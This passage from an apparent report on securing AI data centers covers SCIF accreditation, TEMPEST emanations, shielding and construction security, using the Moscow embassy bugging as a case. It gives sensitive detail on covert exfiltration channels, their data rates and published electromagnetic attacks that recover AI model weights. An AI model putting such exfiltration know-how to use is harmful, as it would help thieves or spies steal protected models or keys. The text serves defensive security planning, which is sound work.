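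Letting a company officer accredit the building also creates a conflict of interest. In the government's process, the site security manager prepares the case for accreditation and an outside official judges it. Under the SL5 Standard, the site security manager may do both. Even a chief security officer who had no part in the project works for a company that loses money every week a hall stands idle. An owner could hire outside inspectors to check the work, but the company's own officer would still decide whether to accept their findings.

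The government's specialists also consult classified lists of the technical threats in each location. A company without access to those lists has to guess which foreign intelligence services are active nearby and what equipment they use.

### Why a compliant private building may not qualify

A private company can run an accredited SCIF, but it needs a government sponsor. Defense contractors run SCIFs, and ICS 705-1 has a rule on the alarm certificates they must keep. They have sponsors because they do classified work for an agency. An AI company that only wants to protect its own weights has no SCI to put in the room, so no agency has a reason to sponsor the building, however secure its construction.

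Suppose the company builds a hall to the published specification, then wins a classified contract and offers the hall for it. The company would now have a potential sponsor, but it would have built without an approved construction security plan, and perhaps without records of who worked on the walls. Construction of a SCIF in the United States should involve only US companies employing citizens or certain lawful residents, unless the official accepts other safeguards. An inspector can measure a finished wall but can't easily establish what workers put inside it. The official might accept extra tests, require the owner to open up the walls, or refuse.

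The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that prefabricated structures advertised as built to SCIF standards may also need changes before they can be accredited.

A company can also break the rules before construction starts. The Department of Defense treats the address of a SCIF as sensitive, and builders can't put drawings that identify one on a public website. An AI company that announces a secure hall in a press release would have to persuade the official that the disclosure doesn't matter.

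An owner who thinks a hall may later hold classified work should therefore find a sponsor during planning. If no agency will sponsor the hall that early, the owner can at least vet the builders and keep records as if it had a sponsor. That wouldn't guarantee approval, but it would give the official records to examine.

### An office-sized SCIF and a data hall

The specification has mostly served offices, conference rooms and small computer rooms. To see how well it fits a data hall, we can compare a 30-by-40-foot office SCIF with a 10-foot ceiling to a 150-by-200-foot hall with a 25-foot ceiling. The hypothetical hall has 300 racks drawing 100 kilowatts each, or 30 megawatts in total. These are round numbers for illustration.

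The office has 3,800 square feet of walls, floor and ceiling, and the hall has 77,500. The hall therefore has only about 20 times the office's wall, floor and ceiling area, though it has 25 times the floor area. At the Epoch AI costs per gigawatt quoted earlier, the hall would contain about $900 million of computing hardware, so even an expensive wall would be a small part of the total cost.

Power is harder. Three-phase electricity at 415 volts, a common supply voltage for racks, requires a current of

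$$I = \frac{P}{\sqrt{3}\,V} = \frac{30{,}000{,}000}{\sqrt{3} \times 415} \approx 42{,}000 \text{ amperes}.$$

A large busway (a rigid metal casing with conductors inside) might be rated for 4,000 amperes and run at 80 percent of that. The hall would then need 14 busways, or 28 with a full backup set, while the office needs one small conduit.

Bringing all 28 busways in at a single point would follow the SCIF rule but defeat the purpose of the backup set, because one fire or bomb could destroy both sets. The owner could instead bring power in at 13,800 volts, which would cut the current to about 1,260 amperes, and a few cables could carry that. But the transformers would then be inside the Red Zone, and every electrician who serviced them would need an escort.

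If liquid carries away 80 percent of the heat and air carries the rest, and both warm by 20 degrees Fahrenheit as they pass through the hall, the liquid loop needs about 8,200 gallons of water a minute. Four 12-inch pipes can bring that water in, and four more can take it out.

The remaining 6 megawatts could leave as hot air, which would take about 950,000 cubic feet of air a minute. If the air moves at 1,000 feet a minute, the hall needs 950 square feet of duct openings for supply and another 950 for return. Each total is over 1,400 times the 96 square inches at which bars are required, and together they equal about 11 percent of the wall area. Alternatively, the owner could put air coolers inside the hall and connect them to the water supply, which would take only one more pair of 12-inch pipes and two modest ducts for fresh air.

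| | Office SCIF | Hall with air coolers inside | Hall with air coolers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1,200 sq ft | 30,000 sq ft | 30,000 sq ft |
| Walls, floor and ceiling | 3,800 sq ft | 77,500 sq ft | 77,500 sq ft |
| Power openings | 1 conduit | 28 busways | 28 busways |
| Cooling water openings | None | 10 pipes | 8 pipes |
| Air openings | 2 ducts, 1.2 sq ft each | 2 ducts, about 3 sq ft each | 38 ducts, 50 sq ft each |
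| Total area of openings | About 2.4 sq ft | About 42 sq ft | About 1,930 sq ft |

The table leaves out doors, sprinklers and data cables. It assumes that each busway needs a one-square-foot opening, that the office needs one cubic foot of air a minute per square foot of floor, and that fresh air replaces a quarter of the air in the hall every hour. Different assumptions would change the numbers, but most would still leave a large gap between the last two columns.

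With its air coolers inside, the hall has slightly less open area for its size than the office. The SCIF rules then fit reasonably well, although inspectors have to check 40 openings instead of three. With the coolers outside, the builders can still comply by fitting bars in 38 very large ducts. Bars six inches apart stop a person from climbing through, but someone could still push a small device between them, and radio signals could leak out unless the owner added special shielding.

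Putting the air coolers inside the hall also has a drawback, because technicians then need escorts to enter the Red Zone for repairs. Most owners would still do better to put the coolers inside from the start, since they can hire escorts whenever they need them. Moving the coolers inside once the hall is running would mean finding floor space among the racks, laying new pipes and sealing the old ducts.

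The SL5 Standard gives architects little guidance on this choice. Its facilities chapter requires that openings for air, power and fire suppression "maintain perimeter integrity," but it has no separate rule for cooling water and sets no limit on the number or size of openings.

### AI705

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that ICD 705 is an imperfect fit and write that SL5 may generally require an updated version, possibly with additions for AI data centers and for SCIFs used in AI work. The Foundation for American Innovation had also recommended an overlay, which adds AI-specific requirements to a proven standard. It found that, outside classified settings, current data center standards rarely require enough protection against stray signals.

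The Task Force has since started on such an overlay, called AI705. Luis Cosio, who helped write the SL5 Standard, was scheduled to present it on July 23, 2026, at an online workshop that NIST held as part of its work on standards for secure AI data centers. The talk's title in the agenda from NIST (2026) describes AI705 as an overlay on ICD 705 for "Nation-State Secure Work Areas" and for protection against stray signals at frontier AI data centers. The talk was one of four in a 100-minute session, so Cosio probably had about 25 minutes.

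Neither the overlay nor any slides from the talk appear to be public. The title suggests that the overlay covers both the offices where people work on protected models and the signals that escape from the computers. The title doesn't show whether AI705 limits the size of cooling ducts, spells out the subsets of ICD 705, or brings in an accrediting official from outside the company. For now, an architect who wants to follow the SL5 Standard has to work from the 2021 specification and agree on the pipes and ducts with the owner's security chief.

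## What signals escape from running computers, and how are they shielded?

A wall that stops people may still let signals through. Changes in the current in a chip, cable or power supply produce a faint electromagnetic field, and some of those changes depend on the data. Emanations are unintended signals, whether electromagnetic, electrical or acoustic, that can reveal what a machine is processing. Intelligence agencies already knew about them when the researcher Wim van Eck publicly demonstrated in 1985 that someone in a van outside a building could pick up the radio waves from a computer monitor and rebuild the picture on a television.

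The US government calls the study and control of such signals TEMPEST. Much TEMPEST guidance is classified, but the National Security Agency (NSA) has released *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995) by NSTISSC, the committee that then set security policy for the government's most sensitive networks. The guide warns that a group of machines can leak even if each one passes its test, because the cables between them also radiate. Testing one rack in a laboratory therefore can't show that a hall of 300 racks is safe.

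### Routes out of the hall

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the physical routes by which data can leave a data center. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, imagined inspectors checking whether a country was secretly breaking an AI treaty, so it assumed that the data center's owner might hide transmitters in their own machines. An AI company defending its models faces the same problem if a foreign intelligence service plants a device or malicious software in its hardware.

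The table gives rates, in thousands of bits per second (kbps), that MIRI collected or estimated for data sent on purpose. Accidental leaks usually carry much less data.

| Route | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 100 kbps | Ordinary memory chips under malicious control, through 15 cm of concrete |
| Ultrasound in air | 180 kbps | Purpose-built transmitter, 6 m away |
| Power line | 1 kbps | Malicious software alone, varying the processor's power use |
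| Power line | Several thousand kbps | A hidden modem |
| Cooling water | Hundreds of kbps | Voltage signals in the water; an unverified estimate |
| Solid steel | 17,000 kbps | Purpose-built devices, through 63.5 mm of steel |
| Magnetic field | 0.04 kbps | Malicious software, 1.5 m away, through a metal cage |

Concrete does little to block radio signals, and steel carries vibrations very well from a device pressed against it. Metal walls do block airborne sound, however, because they reflect nearly all of it.

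Pipes, ducts and beams can unintentionally carry signals out of a building. NSTISSC calls these fortuitous conductors. Some are easy to miss, such as the steel wire that strengthens some fiber-optic cables. The optical fiber doesn't radiate, but the wire can conduct a signal. Liquid cooling makes fortuitous conductors more important in AI data centers because the pipes start at the chips.

### Distance and decibels

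Engineers measure the weakening of a signal, or attenuation, in decibels (dB):

$$A = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

where $P$ is the signal's power. Every 10 dB divides the power by ten, so 20 dB leaves a hundredth of it, 60 dB leaves a millionth and 100 dB leaves a ten-billionth. Barriers one after another add up, at least roughly. A wall that gives 30 dB around a cabinet that gives 60 dB gives about 90 dB.

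The effect of distance can also be measured in decibels. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so moving an antenna from 1 meter to 100 meters away reduces the power it receives by 40 dB. With a 100 dB shield, an antenna one meter outside the shield would receive about as much as an antenna 100 kilometers from an unshielded machine. Signals in a pipe or a power cable fade far more slowly, so distance protects much less against them.

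NSTISSC's guidance therefore starts from the inspectable space, the area around the equipment where either nobody could practically intercept signals or the owner has the legal right to find and remove a listening device. A private company can search only its own property. If someone else's warehouse stands 15 meters from the hall, the inspectable space on that side is at most 15 meters deep, so NSTISSC's strictest advice applies, which covers anything under 20 meters. Above 100 meters the advice is much looser.

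### Separation, grounding and filters

Red and black apply to equipment as well as to rooms. Red machines process unencrypted secrets, and black ones handle only encrypted or unclassified data. They are kept apart because a black wire beside a red machine can pick up its signal and carry it outside. According to *MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook, separating red from black isn't the same as TEMPEST protection, and a building with perfect separation can still leak signals.

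For ordinary commercial equipment with 20 to 100 meters of inspectable space, NSTISSC recommends only one meter between a red machine and any black power line, outgoing black wire or outgoing fortuitous conductor. It warns that such an installation may still be risky. Red and black wires should be 5 centimeters apart, or 15 centimeters if they run side by side for more than 30 meters. Radio transmitters should be at least three meters from red machines.

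Even one meter of separation is hard to achieve in a data hall, where wiring for lights, fire alarms and leak detectors runs close to the racks. An owner can treat that wiring as red as long as it stays inside the hall. Where it leaves, an isolator can convert the electrical signal to light and back, so that no metal crosses the boundary. According to NSTISSC, good isolators provide more than 120 dB of isolation.

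**Grounding** gives stray currents an easy path back to their source, so they don't spread through the building. But a long, thin ground wire can make things worse by acting as an antenna. NSTISSC wants ground leads no longer than a twentieth of the wavelength of the highest frequency that matters. At one gigahertz, which is within the range of modern memory chips, that is 1.5 centimeters. No wire from a rack to the floor is that short, so at these frequencies the owner also needs shielding.

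**Power filters** let through the electricity supply's 50 or 60 cycles per second and block higher frequencies. NSTISSC considers one filter for the whole facility expensive and generally less effective than filters at each machine, partly because heavy currents overwhelm a filter's coils. It doesn't require a filter if the facility's transformer is inside the inspectable space and draws an average of 100 kilovolt-amperes or more. This is presumably because so many machines share the supply that no single one stands out, though a single AI rack draws about 100 kilovolt-amperes by itself.

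Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless require dedicated power conditioning in every Red Zone. Their stricter rule makes sense if the owner fears planted devices, which can be built to send signals that stand out from the noise. But filters don't block all such signals. MIRI notes that commercial TEMPEST-grade filters still pass some in the kilohertz range. It estimates that each cable could leak 10 kbps this way when the signal is as strong as the noise. With the 64 power cables MIRI counts for a pod of eight racks, the total is 640 kbps.

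### Foil walls and steel boxes

Two government documents cover radio shielding, and contractors often confuse them. The specification that accompanies ICD 705, the US rules for SCIFs, shows a wall with a layer of metal foil between sheets of drywall, to be used when the government's specialist asks for it. NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106, specifies how a shielded room must perform.

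According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a guide for shielding engineers, the foil wall can't meet the NSA's shielding figures, which reach 100 dB at 10 gigahertz. The foil covers only the walls and turns six to eight inches onto the floor and ceiling, so signals can go over and under it. Screws holding the second layer of drywall puncture it. The maker's data show that even unpunctured foil falls short of 100 dB above 1.5 gigahertz. ICD 705 sets no radio requirements for doors, filters or pipes, although the magazine considers these of limited value unless the shielding encloses the whole room.

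A room that meets NSA 94-106 has metal on all six sides, and builders treat every opening to limit leaks. Manufacturers sell such rooms as standard products. The data sheet for ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012) specifies 100 dB of shielding from 200 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Magnetic shielding drops to 56 dB at 10 kilohertz and 20 dB at 1 kilohertz, so the slow magnetic channel in the table can get through a shielded room.

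Thickness hardly matters at radio frequencies. MIRI calculates that one millimeter of mild steel is about 140 times as thick as the depth to which an 800-megahertz wave penetrates, with about 9 dB of loss at each step. What limits a real enclosure is its openings:

- A long, thin gap leaks much more than a small round hole of the same area. At 10 gigahertz, a slit only 1.5 centimeters long radiates efficiently, however narrow it is. Seams therefore need welds or closely spaced clamps, and doors need metal contacts along every edge.
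- Air can pass through a honeycomb of metal tubes. A tube that is narrow enough doesn't let a radio wave travel along it, and the wave dies out inside. To block everything below 10 gigahertz, the tube must be less than about 0.7 inches wide. A quarter-inch tube one inch long gives roughly 120 dB.
- A 12-inch cooling pipe is far too wide to work that way, so it needs its own treatment where it crosses the shield.
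- Fiber can pass through a narrow metal tube like the ones in the air vents, as long as the cable contains no metal.

The honeycombs also affect where to put the air coolers. In the hypothetical 300-rack hall from the last section, coolers outside the hall required 38 ducts of 50 square feet each. Filling one of those ducts with quarter-inch honeycomb takes more than 100,000 tubes, and the fans have to push air through all of them. With the coolers inside, only two small ducts need honeycomb.

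Shielding that contains leaking signals can also help protect against sabotage by electromagnetic pulse. *MIL-HDBK-232A* notes that a building with adequate protection against the pulse from a nuclear explosion already has much of the TEMPEST protection it needs. The pulse is far stronger than a leaking signal and travels inward instead of outward, but metal walls and filtered cables help against both.

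### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Published attacks on AI chips have so far recovered parts of small models, mostly with a sensor right next to the chip. The attacker records the chip's electromagnetic signal while it processes known inputs, guesses values for a weight, predicts the signal each value would produce, and keeps the value whose predicted signal best matches the recordings.

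One of the best-known attacks is BarraCUDA, published in 2025. According to a survey, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), its target was an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. The attackers had physical access to the device, knew the model's architecture and could choose its inputs. They recovered weights from a type of neural network used for images, using about 15 million recordings made over 10 days.

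*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered weights from the specialized units that do most of the computation in modern AI models, whereas BarraCUDA had attacked a graphics chip's general-purpose units. This was again a close-range attack on a small device, running a two-layer network. The team also tested an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights. With the antenna one meter away, behind a pane of glass, they detected signals that depended on the weights.

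The long-range result is quite limited. To test whether they could recover a weight, Horvath and colleagues assumed they already knew seven weights in a group of eight and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top of the list. They call exploiting such signals "not yet practical." Less secret information was easier to get, since they could count the tokens the model generated just by looking at the signal.

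Extracting a whole model remains an unsolved problem. By one estimate, each weight takes up to $2^{44}$ guesses, or about 18 trillion, even if the attacker can hold the other inputs to the calculation constant, which a language model normally prevents. A model with a billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has, would take up to about $2 \times 10^{22}$ guesses, each of which must be compared with a large set of recordings. Neither study tested an attack on a data center chip in a working rack, where dozens of other chips would add noise.

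Companies often adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and a thief who already has the public model needs to steal only those. This is less of a risk for a company that trains its own models from scratch.

Horvath and colleagues conclude that metal shielding would solve the problem of attackers picking up signals from a distance. Shielding doesn't help against someone who can put a probe on the chip, so the owner depends on guards, escorts and inspections to prevent that.

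### How long a leak takes

Suppose that a steady 5 kbps escapes from a hall and that every bit is useful to the thief. MIRI uses this figure as an example of a leak that its inspectors could tolerate. The time to leak a secret is its size in bits divided by the rate. A 70-gigabyte model has 560 billion bits, so

$$t = \frac{5.6 \times 10^{11}}{5{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.5\ \text{years}.$$

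| Secret | Size | At 5 kbps | At 100 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| A page of code | 4 kilobytes | 6 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Medium-sized model | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years | 65 days |
| Large model | 1 terabyte | 51 years | 2.5 years |

At 5 kbps, a large model would leak so slowly that its owner would probably have replaced it long before a spy had all of it, but an encryption key would leak before anyone could react. The key may be worth as much as the model, because companies encrypt weights when they store them or send them between buildings. A spy who has copied an encrypted terabyte from a backup drive needs only the 32-byte key to read it. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier work that attacked encryption from beyond close range, and MIRI mentions researchers who stole encryption keys in 2013 by listening to a computer's faint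 sounds.

More shielding slows a leak predictably. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data, $C = B \log_2(1 + S/N)$, where $B$ is the range of frequencies available and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal to noise. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the rate is nearly proportional to the signal, so each additional 10 dB cuts it tenfold. If the 5 kbps leak is already that faint, adding shielding has this effect:

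| Added shielding | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a 70-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 51 seconds | 3,500 years |
| 60 dB | 14 hours | 3.5 million years |
| 70 dB | 6 days | 35 million years |
| 100 dB | 16 years | 35 billion years |

Against someone who can only listen, then, the strongest shielding mainly protects keys, passwords and short pieces of code, since a modest shield is already more than enough for the weights. Based on the table, replacing keys every day may also be a cheaper alternative to 100 dB. A key can leak only while a machine is using it, so an owner who did this would need about 70 dB in this example. This bears on whether racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, a question Thiergart and colleagues leave open. The answer depends on the actual leak rate of an AI rack, which nobody seems to have published.

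A planted transmitter could send a model's weights out through a wall. At the 100 kbps that MIRI reports through concrete, sending the 70-gigabyte model would take about two months. At the rate researchers achieved through solid steel, it would take nine hours. Thiergart and colleagues limit how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights over the network, using hardware that software can't override, but they haven't yet set a number for the limit. That limit is useless if a planted transmitter can send data faster through the wall, so the shield, the filters and the breaks in the pipes together have to keep every other route no faster than the network limit.

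### Is whole-building shielding practical?

Speakers in Bastille's webinar *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape* argued against shielding data centers. They said that shielding costs too much and fails over time, and that "wrapping a data center in foil" is impractical because seals degrade and utilities need openings. They recommended detecting unauthorized radio signals instead. Bastille sells equipment that does this and used the webinar to announce a deal with Oracle, so it benefits if owners follow this advice.

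Engineering guides support part of the objection. *In Compliance Magazine* describes how easily builders ruin foil, and MIRI warns that the airflow, power cables and fiber of AI racks would make 100 dB hard to reach. Size is also a problem. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a US Navy specification, covers rooms under 500 square feet, and the 300-rack hall is 60 times as large. *Shielding Effectiveness Test Points*, a table in US military construction guidance, calls for tests at least every 10 feet along seams. A shield for the hall made from 10-by-10-foot steel sheets would have about 15,500 feet of seams and need about 1,550 test points, not counting doors, vents and pipes. The 30-by-40-foot office would need 76.

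Engineers shield large spaces, and the US Army Corps of Engineers has a separate specification for shielded facilities, *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007). There are standard ways to shield the openings for utilities. Door contacts wear, so owners have reason to test and replace them, much as they test fire alarms. In its summary of the webinar, Bastille gives no figures for how fast seals fail or what upkeep costs.

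Monitoring also can't replace shielding, because a spy who only listens doesn't transmit anything to detect. It is better at finding planted devices. Bastille describes a rogue cellular hotspot found in a server rack, where it sent out data in short bursts. A good shield would have cut the hotspot off from the phone network, and a detector inside would have revealed it, so owners who can afford both should have both.

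### Building, hall, pod or rack

An owner can shield the whole building, a hall, a pod or a single rack. The table compares these options for 300 racks. It assumes that the building has four identical halls and that each rack measures 2 by 4 by 7.5 feet. For a pod of eight racks, it uses MIRI's figures of 68 square meters of panels and 64 power cables. The areas are approximate.

| Shield around | Metal surface | Main openings | Racks affected if it fails a test |
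|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 69,000 sq ft (a quarter of the total) | Loading docks, staff doors, all utilities | 1,200 |
| Hall | 77,500 sq ft | 28 busways, 10 pipes, 2 ducts | 300 |
| Pod | 28,000 sq ft | About 2,400 power cables, plus pipes, air vents and fiber | 8 |
| Rack | 32,000 sq ft | About 2,400 power cables, 600 coolant hoses, plus fiber | 1 |

Shielding the whole building takes only slightly less metal than shielding each hall, and it puts offices, visitors and their phones inside the shield with the protected machines. Office wiring can then pick up the machines' signals and carry them outside. Bastille criticizes this design, and its objection is strongest here.

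A hall has far fewer openings, but each is large, and a filter for a 4,000-ampere busway is difficult to engineer. The vestibules that Thiergart and colleagues require at every entrance help if both doors are shielded, because one door is always closed.

Enclosures around pods or racks can use small filters, which NSTISSC expects to work best. Staff can test one enclosure while the others keep running, and owners can add pod enclosures to existing halls. However, these shields have thousands of openings instead of dozens, and training sends so much data between pods that every enclosure needs many fibers. Opening the door of a rack enclosure also breaks its shield, although the technician can shut that rack down first.

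Thiergart and colleagues want every Red Zone shielded, and they also want racks that meet NSA 94-106 for the machines with direct access to the most protected models. They haven't decided whether those machines must be isolated by rack, room or building. Their standard requires every AI chip that handles protected weights to store its own keys, so the keys are spread across the whole hall. If a company kept its keys in a few servers instead, it could put those servers in a small 100 dB room bought from a catalog and shield everything else lightly.

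For a new hall, a continuous steel shield of moderate strength seems the better investment, with a small 100 dB room for the servers that create and store the company's master keys. The owner can order stronger rack enclosures when ordering the racks. The shield needs testing after the pipes and cables are in, because electricians and plumbers who have never worked on a shielded room can easily drill through it.

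## Who may build the facility, and who watches them?

Construction is the best time for a spy to hide a device in a building. The walls are open, hundreds of people carry tools and boxes in and out, and dust and noise are normal. The site holds little worth stealing yet, so the owner has little reason to pay for guards. A worker needs a few minutes to put a device inside a wall or slab, where it can draw power from the building's wiring, and the next crew covers it up within days. A test can find a hole that an electrician drills through a shield by mistake, but a spy tries to hide a device so that no test will find it.

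An inspector who comes after construction sees only finished surfaces. In the hypothetical 300-rack hall described earlier, the inspector would have to search 77,500 square feet of walls, floor and ceiling, while a spy would have needed only one spot to hide a device. Equipment that detects hidden metal or electronics probably also works badly in a room full of both.

### The construction security plan

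The US government's main defense is the construction security plan, in which the site security manager sets out who may work on a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), what materials they may use and who watches them. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Cofer and Rau, 2022), a briefing for Navy builders, says that getting the accrediting official's approval just before construction is "too late," because the military fixes a project's budget three years before work starts. It recommends a preliminary plan while planners are still working out the scope and cost, and a final one during design.

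Cofer and Rau also think a project is more secure if the owner finishes the design before contractors bid. Developers in a hurry often let design and construction overlap, so crews may pour concrete before anyone has decided which halls will hold model weights.

The site security manager works full time or takes on the role alongside another job, depending on the size of the project. On projects abroad, the manager needs access to the site at any hour and keeps a list of everyone who worked on the building, which goes into the building's permanent file.

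The plan also covers drawings. Under the Department of Defense rules, architects don't label a SCIF as one on their plans. With the manager's approval, they write "controlled area" or something equally vague. A description of how the building could leak stray signals, or of the shielding recommended to prevent it, becomes classified once it is tied to a location. An AI company's drawings won't be classified, but it can follow the same principle. A subcontractor who hangs doors in the office block doesn't need the floor plan of the data hall, so someone has to split the drawings into sets before sending them out.

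### Lighter rules at home than abroad

Inside the United States, the rules on builders are fairly loose. The general advice is to use only US companies with citizens or lawful residents, and the Department of Defense requires this for its own projects. Neither it nor the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the builders to have security clearances. The site security manager may consider identity checks, random searches, barriers and vehicle inspections. Cofer and Rau point out that projects inside the country don't need cleared guards or surveillance technicians.

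The center sorts overseas sites by how likely local intelligence services are to plant devices and how vulnerable the building is. The table simplifies the center's rules and the military's.

| Work | Inside the US | Abroad, low or medium threat | Abroad, high or critical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations, structure, outer walls | US firms, citizens or lawful residents | US firms and citizens | US firms and citizens |
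| Main utilities for a new building | The same | Uncleared workers under surveillance | Uncleared workers under surveillance |
| Finish work, such as closing and painting walls | The same | Americans with Secret clearance | Americans with Top Secret clearance |
| Alarms | US citizens who have passed a background check | Top Secret clearance, or Secret with an escort | Top Secret clearance, or Secret with an escort |
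| Guards | Optional | Required | Required |

On foreign military bases, the accrediting official may let local firms do the general construction if the plan includes safeguards.

Construction surveillance technicians have Top Secret clearances and training in both surveillance and the building trades, so they know what a normal joint looks like. They start watching uncleared workers when work begins on the SCIF or its main utilities, whichever comes first. In countries with a high or critical threat, they also watch the crews who build the public rooms next door. Someone has to observe whenever workers fill in a trench. When the crews finish, the technicians clear and secure the area before handing it over to the guards. The owner can avoid the need for technicians by using only builders with Top Secret clearances.

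American guards with clearances control the gates. They screen every uncleared worker, vehicle and piece of equipment entering or leaving, and search parts of the site at random. Uncleared workers supply fingerprints and personal details where local law allows, and get a security briefing before their first day. If one of them leaves under unusual circumstances, the manager must report it.

How much cleared labor a project needs depends heavily on what counts as finish work. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists jobs such as closing up walls, taping wallboard, fitting trim and painting. Cofer and Rau also include mechanical and electrical services. Their broader definition might add a few days' work in an office SCIF, but in a data hall it would add the coolant pipes and busways, which are most of what contractors install there before the racks arrive.

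Thiergart and colleagues set no rules for builders in their facilities chapter, so a company has to take them from the US rules. The rules for domestic construction seem too weak for SL5 because they rely heavily on the difficulty of running spies inside the United States, which an SL5 attacker has had decades to overcome. The rules for building in hostile countries are a better model, and a private company can adopt them at home without a waiver.

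A company can't copy all of those rules, though. When US officials allow foreign workers on a SCIF abroad, they check the workers' names against CIA files and ask the host country's agencies about them. An AI company has to rely on public records, references and interviews.

### Materials nobody knew were for a secure room

A spy could tamper with materials on their way to the site without ever being there. For SCIFs abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center divides materials into inspectable and non-inspectable. A material counts as non-inspectable if the site lacks an approved way to inspect it.

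Staff may buy inspectable materials from American suppliers without restrictions and ship them by ordinary means, as long as they inspect the materials before use. Non-inspectable materials must travel from the seller either with a courier who keeps them under control around the clock or in a container that shows tampering. If the courier loses sight of them, nobody may use them in the SCIF. On arrival, non-inspectable materials go into a locked storage area with solid walls from floor to ceiling, under the control of Americans with clearances.

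Cleared staff can also buy non-inspectable materials locally if they choose at random. They typically pick from three or more suppliers, give no notice, don't mention the SCIF and take what is on the shelf. The center advises against returning to the same shops, because a foreign intelligence service could notice the pattern.

Another method is to pick pieces for the SCIF from the general stock for the whole building. Staff may take up to 35 percent of the stock in countries with a low or medium threat and 25 percent elsewhere, unless they can inspect every piece. If a spy has planted devices in $n$ pieces and a fraction $f$ of the stock goes into the SCIF, the chance that at least one device gets in is about

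$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 0.25$, a single device has a 25 percent chance of ending up in a selected room, and the chance that at least one of ten devices does is 94 percent. So random selection doesn't stop a spy who can tamper with many pieces. But on average, seven or eight of the ten devices would end up in ordinary rooms, where a plumber might find one.

A large campus could use this method for simple materials. Three layers of gypsum board on the walls of the 300-rack hall take about 1,640 sheets, so if the staff use 25 percent of the stock, they would choose those sheets from about 6,600. The method doesn't work for a transformer or pump that the manufacturer builds to order, so the owner has to examine the origin of that equipment.

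### The US embassy in Moscow

In December 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on matching terms for building new embassies in each other's capitals. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, a Soviet contractor would do the site work, foundations and structure of the American building with Soviet materials. Soviet workers would install the other systems under American supervision, with materials the Americans chose. Only the interior finishing of the top four of the eight floors was to be entirely American work, so even on those floors the Soviet contractor would build the slabs and columns.

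Construction of the U.S. embassy office building in Moscow began in 1979. In August 1985, the Americans locked the Soviet workers out, and an inspection indicated that the building was "permeated with Soviet eavesdropping devices," according to *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's audit agency. Builders finished the rest of the embassy complex in 1986, but the office building stood about 65 percent complete for years.

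The devices account for only part of the project's extra spending up to 1987. The State Department had expected the whole complex to cost $75 million to $100 million, but Congress had appropriated $192 million by that year. GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987) attributes the increase to poor Soviet materials, slow site preparation, security upgrades and design corrections, among other things. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) reports 80 changes to the contracts with American firms, which added $10.9 million.

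In late 1989, the administration proposed to demolish everything above the basement and build eight new floors on the same foundations for $270 million. Security measures made up most of that cost. The State Department had considered three other options, at estimated costs of $222 million to $336 million:

- demolish the building down to the fourth floor and rebuild from there;
- build new offices on another site and turn the existing structure into apartments;
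- finish the building for unclassified work and put up a secure eight-story annex elsewhere.

The department thought that each of these was too expensive, too slow or not secure enough. GAO warned that all the estimates might be too low, and calculated that inflation and delays had already added about $13 million to the $270 million plan. Congress didn't provide the money for 1991 and asked for more design work on two of the four options. Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, complained about the delay but conceded that the "potential solutions are universally unsavory."

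In late 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, Vadim Bakatin, who then ran the Soviet security service, gave the American ambassador the plans of the listening devices and a case of the instruments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*. The Americans still didn't finish the building as it stood, presumably because they couldn't know whether the plans were complete.

A new agreement in June 1992 allowed Americans to build with American materials. Congress appropriated $240 million but withheld the money until it approved a plan in October 1994. Starting in January 1997, architects and builders with Top Secret clearances took the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. The fifth floor became a transition to the restricted area above. The State Department declared the building ready for use on May 5, 2000, almost 15 years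 after the lockout.

The US embassy in Moscow is an extreme case, since an AI company in Texas doesn't have to hire its enemy's builders, but it shows that finding the devices hidden in a building may not be enough to make the building trustworthy again. The Americans knew about the devices by the mid-1980s, had some of the best technical experts in the world, and eventually got the plans from the people who planted them, yet they still chose to replace the top of the building.

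### The African Union headquarters

The evidence is much weaker in the other well-known case, the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and a Chinese state company built. The building opened in January 2012. In January 2018, the French newspaper Le Monde reported, based on unnamed sources, that the organization's servers had sent data to Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. every night for five years. Technicians had supposedly noticed heavy traffic when the offices were empty. Le Monde also reported that the organization had replaced its servers and that a search had found microphones in desks and walls.

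China's ambassador to the African Union called the story absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the organization's executive commission, also dismissed the allegations. Nobody has published the network records that would confirm or refute them, so they remain unproven.

If Le Monde was right, most of the damage came through the computers and network, which the supplier had also installed, rather than through anything in the concrete. An owner who watches the builders closely but accepts a ready-made network from the same contractor would be exposed in the same way. A network with no outside connection, which Thiergart and colleagues require, would have stopped the nightly transfers but not the microphones.

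### Who builds an ordinary data center

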